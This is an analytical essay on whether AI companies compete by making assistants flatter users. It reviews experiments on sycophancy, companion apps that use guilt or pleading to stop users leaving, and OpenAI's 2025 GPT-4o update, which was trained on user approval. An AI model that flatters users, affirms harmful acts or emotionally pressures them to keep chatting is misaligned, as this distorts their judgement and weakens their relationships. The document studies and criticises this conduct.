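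In the raw figures, turnout is about 0.2 percentage points higher for every ten additional advertisements per adult. Most of this difference arises because campaigns advertise where people were more likely to vote anyway, and a comparison of neighbouring counties shows an effect close to zero. But advertising does change vote shares. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point.

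Although turnout barely moved, advertising may have changed who voted. Using voter records, Spenkuch and Toniatti found that registered Democrats near these borders were five or six percentage points less likely to vote than registered Republicans. Just across the border, where people saw about twenty more advertisements favouring the Democrat, the difference was almost two points smaller. Advertising seems to bring out some of a candidate's supporters and keep some of the opponent's at home, and the two effects offset each other in total turnout. Total use of AI assistants could likewise stay level while flattery attracts lonely people and puts off people who find it irritating.

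In 2008, Barack Obama and John McCain together spent an estimated $366 million on television advertising, and its effects largely cancelled out. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that it affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, at a cost of roughly $170 each. If Obama had cut his advertising to McCain's level, his lead would have shrunk by more than half a million votes.

Both campaigns could have saved money by advertising less, but McCain had more reason to want a mutual cut. The average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Obama and almost 30 for McCain, so halving both numbers would also have halved Obama's advantage. Voters might not have lost much. If the advertisements were teaching people something useful, one might expect those registered with neither party to be more likely to vote after seeing more of them. Spenkuch and Toniatti found no such effect, though this is only an indirect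 test.

### Telling stolen users from new ones

A tactic can look like pure business stealing to the company that uses it and still raise total use. Suppose someone spends 50 hours a year with each of two assistants. One company makes its assistant more flattering, and the person now spends 60 hours with it. The company sees the same 10-hour increase whether the time came from the rival or from sleep and friends. If it came from the rival, both assistants return to 50 hours once both flatter, and removing the flattery from both leaves total use unchanged. If it came from sleep or friends, both assistants go up to 60 hours once both flatter, and removing the flattery from both cuts total use by 20 hours.

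Market data can also overstate how much advertising wins customers from rivals. When Shapiro analysed the antidepressant figures without allowing for lasting differences between places or for changes over time, advertising appeared to be mainly business stealing. He suggests that companies advertised more where people already preferred their brand, which made the advertising seem better at winning share than it was. Comparing AI companies' market shares with how flattering their assistants are could go wrong for a similar reason, if companies make their assistants most flattering to the people who already like those assistants best.

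If flattery only moves users from one assistant to another, removing it from every assistant would cost the companies little. If it increases the total time people spend with assistants, the companies would lose income, as the crisps makers would, and users would get that time back. Some might see more of their friends, but the switch from crisps to other junk food suggests that others would move to the closest substitute, such as a social media feed.

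Companies would also look for other ways to compete. Cigarette makers turned to print, and in the simulated crisps ban, makers cut their prices. An assistant that is already free can't become cheaper, so its maker might allow more usage, improve its answers, or switch to a form of emotional pull that the limit doesn't cover.

### Where flattery differs from an advertisement

An advertisement is separate from the product, whereas an assistant's flattery is part of it. A ban on crisps advertising doesn't change the crisps, so it can improve people's diets only if they buy fewer crisps or choose different ones. Removing flattery is more like taking salt out of the crisps, because it can help people who keep using the assistant just as much, even where the flattery had no effect on market share or total use. It also takes away something that some users enjoyed.

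For the same reason, an AI company probably keeps more of the new use its flattery creates than Zoloft's maker kept of the new prescriptions its advertising created. A person who enjoys an assistant's praise is already using that assistant, with no doctor to recommend another brand. Someone who finds one chatbot pleasant company might try a second, but this effect seems weaker than the effect of a commercial about depression on prescriptions for rival drugs. AI companies therefore have less reason than drug makers to hold back for fear of helping their competitors.

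The worry about new competitors also applies only partly to assistants. A cigarette commercial could introduce smokers to a new brand, while flattery reaches only people who have already opened the assistant. Limiting flattery should therefore do less to protect established companies, although a newcomer with a weaker model might depend on warmth to keep its first users.

Advertising also wears off. Shapiro estimates that 90 percent of an antidepressant commercial's effect on brand choice disappears within two months, and 90 percent of its effect on the whole market within six. An assistant can flatter its user again in every conversation and fit the praise to what that person has told it, which also makes the effect harder for outsiders to study. Researchers could measure the effect of commercials by comparing neighbouring counties because everyone in a television market gets the same local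 commercials and someone keeps a record of them. No comparable public record exists of how much an assistant flattered each user, so much of the best evidence on whether flattery wins users has to come from experiments, including the companies' own.

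## What flattery gains for the company and costs the user

Experiments suggest that people prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that argues with them, but that a company gains little or nothing by making an already flattering assistant flatter more. A company therefore seems to have more to lose by flattering less than its rivals than it could gain by flattering more.

None of these experiments tracks real customers as they switch between brands. Researchers usually pay people from an online panel to talk to an assistant, then ask how good it was and whether they would use it again. The answers show what people like and expect to do, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually cancel a subscription. Many of these studies also measure harm to users, and the evidence is clearer for worse judgement and lower satisfaction with other people than for lost time.

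### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people. The study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and seven models that anyone can download. The companies have since released newer models.

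The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. To see how the models would react to plainly bad behaviour, they also collected 6,560 statements in which someone mentions doing something harmful or dishonest, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work.

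For the advice requests and the harmful statements, another model read each answer and judged whether it clearly approved of what the user had done or planned, clearly disapproved, or did neither. For the quarrels, the models had to give a verdict. The "action endorsement rate" is the number of clear approvals divided by the total number of clear approvals and clear disapprovals.

People affirmed the user in 39 percent of the advice requests, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the user in 51 percent of the quarrels and affirmed 47 percent of the harmful statements. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than people do, matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is best read as a gap of 49 percentage points.

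The approval rate excludes most answers because they took no clear side. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. A model that usually offers neutral tips and occasionally says "good for you" could therefore have a very high approval rate. Cheng and colleagues tried other ways of counting, including some that used the neutral answers, and the models still approved much more often than people. The comparison on quarrels is also lopsided, since the researchers chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, which made the human rate zero. Even so, the models told about half of those writers that they were not at fault.

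### Quarrels with friends and family

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. Forum readers had judged the writer wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an answer that sided with either the writer or the forum. One experiment also varied whether the answer sounded like a warm friend or a machine, and the other told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

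In the live experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. The table compares people who got flattering answers with people who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
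|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, answer labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest when people discussed something that had really happened to them. On seven-point scales, the live conversation shifted their belief that they were right by about one point and their willingness to make amends by half a point. Neither the warm style nor the AI label made a significant difference to these judgements, so telling users they are talking to a machine or banning gushing language would probably not protect them.

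The flattering chatbot also did better on nearly every measure a company would care about. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and honesty 6 to 9 percent more. In the live experiment, willingness to return was 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

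These figures may overstate what a company gains from ordinary flattery, because the other chatbot was unusually harsh. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering version approved about as often as commercial models do, but few companies would sell an assistant instructed in advance to treat the customer as wrong. The experiment didn't test how people like something in between, which a company considering a somewhat more honest assistant would want to know.

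### When extra flattery stops paying

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the opposite change, from ordinary flattery to more of it. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund. Before some decisions, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT. Before others, they talked with a version also instructed to make them feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards. Of the ordinary version's arguments, 62 percent supported the person's leaning, and the extra instruction raised this to 77 percent.

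Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and chose whether a later conversation should use the same one or a different one. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1 percent of participants, so everyone had a small reason to choose carefully. The more flattering version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference is only weakly significant.

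All three differences are tiny. They don't show that people dislike flattery, but they make it hard to believe that people strongly want more of it. Which model participants used mattered much more to them. They were over 5 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o, so a company trying to win these users would have done better to improve its model than to make it more agreeable.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the comparisons differ. People can prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that blames them, and still see no benefit in one that supports them even more strongly. The tasks differ too. Someone who has fallen out with their sister may badly want to hear that they were right, while someone deciding how to invest a few dollars could lose money if the chatbot only agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people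 have a preferred level of validation and that ordinary assistants may already be close to it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this idea more directly by comparing four versions of the same model. They left one unchanged, told another to be objective (respectful but willing to disagree), and told the other two to be mildly or strongly flattering. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82 percent of the time, the unchanged version 60 percent and the strongly flattering version 9 percent.

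Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest advantage, though the much larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann makes a big one unlikely.

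Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. But their own participants gave the most truthful version the worst ratings for respect and satisfaction. A company would build a different assistant if it relied on the survey instead of ratings after each conversation.

When people can compare assistants side by side, a small majority choose the one that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone, so the neutral version wasn't told to sound colder. When asked which version they would most like to continue with,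 54.6 percent picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The other 45 percent preferred a version that stayed neutral or argued with them. A company that offered such an assistant would have plenty of potential customers, provided they could find it. It would probably do worse among people who want advice about their private lives, as everyone in this study did.

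### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

A single conversation may be a poor guide to what people will want after a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied emotional warmth, which overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same. The researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it either sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user, at five strengths from −1 to +1. A relationship-seeking version joked, talked about its supposed feelings and showed interest in the user's life. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

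People liked moderate warmth best, rating the model highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at full strength, where its displays of emotion seem to have put them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so companies may have had some room to make their assistants warmer before users objected.

The advantage of the relationship-seeking versions shrank with time. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

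But people kept wanting the warm assistants even as they liked them less. Those with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and the difference grew over the month. At the end they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, one extra person came to want the assistant more while liking it less. A company that tests its assistant on first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will keep enjoying warmth, and could underestimate how much they will keep wanting it.

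The appeal of affirmation may last longer than that of warmth. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to an affirming assistant felt more understood by it as the weeks went by, and kept finding it more helpful than a neutral one. This study and the one on warmth used different models and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These results fit the earlier example in which users enjoy flattery up to a certain intensity and leave if it goes higher. If people get used to a cooler assistant, as Kirk and colleagues' participants did, a company that limits flattery while its competitors don't may lose fewer users than you would expect from a one-afternoon test.

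### Messages that delay a goodbye

Companion apps can keep people chatting more directly, by making it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four rounds and then said goodbye, 200 times with each app. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used emotional pressure to try to hold the user back, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a mental wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

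To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered either with kind wishes or with one of five replies modelled on those from the apps, and people could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results of both experiments.

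| Reply to the user's goodbye | Seconds in the chat afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 60 |
| Asks whether they are leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for them and begs them to stay | 42 | 70 |

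Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. They stayed out of curiosity after "one more thing," and partly out of anger after the more forceful replies, rather than because they were having fun. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the person had written at least one more message. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they were polite about it. Some offered to come back later, out of the courtesy they would show a clingy friend.

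The forceful replies carry a risk for the company, which can deter it from using them. People who read about the companion that begged or grabbed were much more inclined to quit, warn others and think the company deserved a lawsuit. The most effective reply, "One more thing", kept people six times as long as an ordinary goodbye and caused no measurable backlash. People rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they didn't seem to mind much. A company that compared versions by time spent would choose this reply, and checking for angry customers would give it no reason to change its mind.

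The gain for the company is still uncertain. An extra 82 seconds on one occasion is worth little unless it becomes a habit, and the trick may stop working once users learn that the "one more thing" is nothing much. The people who rated their intention to quit saw only a single exchange and had no actual app to quit. De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, but their experiments don't show whether these replies speed up or slow that loss.

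### What users notice

Some users recognise flattery and find it tiresome. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments posted in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One programmer complained that every answer began by praising the question. Others had noticed that the assistant changed its position when they reworded a question.

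Several users had tested whether ChatGPT would flatter them. A startup founder proposed ideas with obvious flaws, and ChatGPT supported every one. Other people gave the same work to Claude or Gemini to see whether they were more critical. Most of these methods only work if the user already knows what a good answer looks like.

Some users who noticed the flattery still wanted it. Noshin and colleagues describe people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who looked for affirming answers for comfort. Others in the same forum worried about such users, and some compared their own need for ChatGPT's approval to an addiction. About 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned addiction, by a rough count based on word lists.

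We can't estimate from the forum how many users notice flattery, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to it. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants were equally likely to call the flattering and critical chatbots objective, fair or honest. Flattery is evidently harder to spot when a chatbot supports the user in a quarrel than when it praises a routine question about code.

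### Worse judgement

Whether flattery has harmed someone depends on what we compare it with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by two comparisons, one with a world without the AI companion and one with a world where its makers designed it more responsibly. The second is more useful for judging limits on flattery, because a limit would leave people with a less flattering assistant rather than none.

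By that standard, Cheng and colleagues have shown that the kind of answer people get changes how they judge a quarrel, but not how much of the change comes from flattery. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the experiments had no group that made up its mind without AI, so the flattering chatbot may have talked people out of apologising, or the accusing one may have talked them into it. In the live experiment, the researchers also looked for ambiguous quarrels, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

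In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral assistant, one conversation with an affirming assistant made people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict and no less likely to consider that person's point of view. Blame isn't the same as willingness to make amends, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But a good part of the gap in the earlier experiments probably came from the accusing assistant.

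Flattery can also stop people from finding out that they are wrong. In Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from a chatbot. The rule was that the numbers had to be even. Suppose someone guesses that each number must be two higher than the last. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, and the person becomes more confident without learning anything. An ordinary chatbot hindered people as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. When people saw random even numbers instead, 29.5 percent found the rule, nearly five times the share who found it with the ordinary chatbot.

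This is good evidence of harm, but the comparison is demanding because nobody gives us an unbiased set of examples in ordinary life. Studies of other tasks found little or no harm. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did slightly better on questions with a correct answer after talking to an ordinary chatbot than without one. Flattery probably does the most damage when a person starts with a wrong idea and can't quickly test it, like the owner of a doomed café or someone who has misjudged a friend.

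### Time taken from other things

The evidence of harm is weakest for lost time. De Freitas and colleagues measured extra time directly, but it came to about a minute, and they couldn't observe what people would otherwise have done with it. These people were about to close the app, so the minute probably wasn't taken from a rival assistant. If so, it counts as a very small market expansion.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked people over three weeks how much time they spent with others, and found practically no difference between those with an affirming assistant and those with a neutral one. But each participant had 12 scheduled conversations and wasn't free to talk more often, so the study couldn't test whether flattery leads people to spend hours a night talking to an assistant.

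Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of conversations too. They suggest that heavy use could crowd out healthier activities, as social media sometimes does, but they didn't measure this. After four weeks, people with the warm versions and people with the cool ones did not differ in emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.

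Kirk and colleagues read that result as a possible missed benefit. Compared with a separate group that talked to the AI only once, people who discussed emotional matters for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. But participants weren't randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them, and the difference is between topics, not between warmer and cooler assistants. Knox and colleagues also list lost time among the harms that companions might cause, as a hypothesis for others to test.

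### Weaker relationships

The remaining studies by Ibrahim and colleagues give the best evidence on relationships. In the first, 228 people said what they look for when they need advice. They wanted more care (by 0.77 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.64) from friends and family than from AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the next study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with an affirming or a neutral version of GPT-4o. The affirming version gave them more of the care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.73) that people usually want from friends and family, but it was no better at giving information.

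Another 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then thought about discussing the problem with someone close to them. After the affirming version, in which the assistant agreed with everything they said, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both effects are small, and people were only imagining the second conversation, minutes after the first.

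In the longest study, 1,364 participants talked to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant over three weeks, or had no assistant. Those with the affirming assistant ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the assistant as to friends and family. The gap between their inclination to turn to the assistant and to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, also on a seven-point scale.

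People didn't feel less understood by their friends than before. The drop in satisfaction was associated with how close the assistant came to making people feel as understood as their friends did. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group, the gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues think an assistant that understands without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A friend who is tired, distracted or inclined to disagree may then seem like a worse listener than they did a month ago.

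The study may have tested flattery where its effect is strongest, because the researchers chose topics where the user was doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. On the other hand, three weeks is a short time in a friendship. Only the lower satisfaction and the greater readiness to consult the assistant come from the three-week study, while the increase in expected effort comes from a single conversation.

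It is reasonable to infer that the relationships themselves get worse, since people who are less satisfied with their friends and less willing to apologise to them may well end up with fewer friends. But these studies collected answers from only one person in each relationship. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people intended to do about a quarrel, not what they did, and did not include the other friend or relative in the experiment.

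## Whether AI companies are racing to flatter users

All the leading AI models flatter their users, but the newest ones don't flatter noticeably more than those of 2024. This fits better with the premise that rivals match each other than with a race still under way. Most of what outsiders know about the companies' internal decisions concerns OpenAI. It made ChatGPT more flattering by training it on users' approval, then made it less flattering, and soon worried that users found it cold.

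### A level that all models share

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The newest models, from 2026, included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money. Each decision had two messages, one for each way a user might be leaning. Another model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

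All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. A few of the earliest were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the share of supporting arguments has shown no statistically significant trend since 2024. The estimate is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, with uncertainty that allows for a rise of up to about 1.4 points a year. By comparison, a single instruction to be more supportive raised the share by 15 points in the experiment with live conversations. Every model was less sycophantic than the version given that instruction, so companies could easily make their assistants much more flattering and have chosen not to.

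A flat trend in flattery could mean that the companies aren't competing, or that they are competing fiercely and have reached an equilibrium. Their similar levels of flattery may also come from similar training instead of rivalry.

The comparison also covers models more than products. Conlon and Schwardmann collected some answers from ChatGPT itself, but otherwise used the companies' programming interfaces, with one standard instruction for every model. In an app, the assistant runs on the company's own instructions and may draw on months of earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general increase.

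First replies can't show whether an assistant gives in after the user has contradicted it three times, or whether a companion app pleads with people who try to leave. The average also weights all 102 models equally, however many people use each one. If the most popular assistant became much more flattering, hundreds of millions of people would notice, but the average would barely change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

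The best-documented change in one assistant's flattery lasted only a few days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before that explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

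Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve updates measured sycophancy. A few users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Managers knew about the testers' doubts but released the update because the users had responded well.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Staff called the most successful one HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly,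 but its popularity in the tests outweighed their objection.

The test of HH complicates the finding that extra flattery gains a company almost nothing, because real ChatGPT users returned more often. But the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory and gave it fresher information. Without a version that had those improvements but less flattery, nobody can tell whether users returned because of the flattery or the improvements.

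After the full release, many users complained. One person jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the assistant's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Rivals had no time to respond, so we can't tell from this episode whether they would have copied a successful increase in flattery.

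The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the last couple of updates when he called ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But the March version was also better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. A company releases a model as a whole, so users who choose it for its coding also get its flattery. Flattery can therefore spread through a market even if it attracts no users itself.

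### What happened when the flattering model went away

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusional ideas. Some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it switched the default, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it back.

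OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It then permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model's personality colder.

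If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it reached in 2025, 0.1 percent of them would be about 800,000 people. That figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted a warm assistant. Users had to choose GPT-4o over the default, and OpenAI had by then made its newer models warmer, so the figure may leave out some such people. It may also include people who liked GPT-4o's stories more than its praise.

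The warmth controls change the competition a little, because a company that offers them doesn't have to set one level to suit the majority, and a user who dislikes gushing can turn it down instead of looking for another assistant. But turning down the warmth may not protect users' judgement, since a machine-like style made no significant difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### How far competition drove these decisions

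The most direct evidence that competition affected OpenAI's decisions about engagement dates from October 2025. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

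OpenAI behaved much as the advertising example predicts for a competitor that holds back alone. It made its assistant less flattering, worried about losing ground, and partly reversed the change. But the reported message did not tell employees to flatter anyone, and a company can also attract 5 percent more daily users with better answers. There is also no public figure for how many people left because of GPT-5's manner or switched to a rival's more flattering assistant.

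About six weeks later, competition led the same company to work on quality. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees that ChatGPT needed to become faster, more reliable and more personalised, according to Newsday's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve the core product. Users still benefit from greater speed and reliability after every company has copied them. Personalisation could make an assistant more useful, for example by remembering a user's nut allergy, or better at flattery, by learning which compliments they like best.

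OpenAI had reason to doubt that more use is always a good sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. The company says its aim is "healthy engagement" and that it looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

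US states have accused OpenAI of acting more deliberately than it says. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the company suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children. PPC Land's report on the case describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI says it was an unintended result of training.

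PPC Land also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". An advantage of this analysis over standard test messages is that it used what people really wrote. But a high ratio doesn't by itself show sycophancy, because "yes" can be the correct answer. It is correct for someone who asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and for most people who ask whether ChatGPT can help with a letter.

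Legal action against OpenAI may bring out more evidence, since internal records could show whether managers discussed rivals' assistants when they decided how agreeable to make their own. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that New York's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in June 2026, as part of an investigation by several states. It covers advertising, sycophantic behaviour and the ways OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously. Eight states have since sued the company over how ChatGPT earns people's trust and responds to vulnerable users, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026).

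Lawsuits already raise the cost of flattery (c in the contest model). Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths.

There is good evidence that competition made OpenAI care more about how often people use ChatGPT, and that training on users' approval made ChatGPT more flattering. But there is no documented case of a company making its assistant more flattering because a rival had done so.

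### What subscriptions and advertising reward

ChatGPT had no advertising when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so a company can care about daily use without selling ads. OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), users at launch could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription, or by staying on the free plan and accepting fewer messages a day. By August 31, 2026, ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

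Other companies earn advertising money from conversations in different ways. Microsoft has created ad formats for its assistant, Copilot, and uses signals from the conversation to make the ads more relevant. Meta uses what people say to its AI features to choose the ads they see across its apps. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to select ads for the AI summaries in its search results.

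By a rough calculation, longer conversations currently bring OpenAI little advertising revenue. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year in advertising revenue is about a dollar per user, although many see no advertisements. If that revenue rose in step with use, getting an average user to talk 10 percent longer would bring in ten cents a year, before the cost of the extra computing. A subscription at an assumed $10 a month brings in $120 a year, so persuading one wavering subscriber to stay for a year would earn as much as getting 1,200 people to talk 10 percent longer.

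On these numbers, flattery that keeps a subscriber loyal is worth far more to the company than flattery that keeps a free user chatting a few minutes longer. This fits with how quickly OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to its paying customers. The difference in value could change as advertising grows. The advertising business went from nothing to a rate of $1 billion a year in under seven months.

Advertising can reward better answers as well as longer conversations. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a company chooses the quality, advertising and price of each plan. A more capable assistant better understands what someone wants to buy, which makes its advertisements more valuable. Advertising can therefore pay for useful service for people who would get none if the company relied on subscriptions alone. But users of the middle plans, which carry some advertisements, get lower quality than they would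 without advertising. Because those plans are less attractive, the company can charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it.

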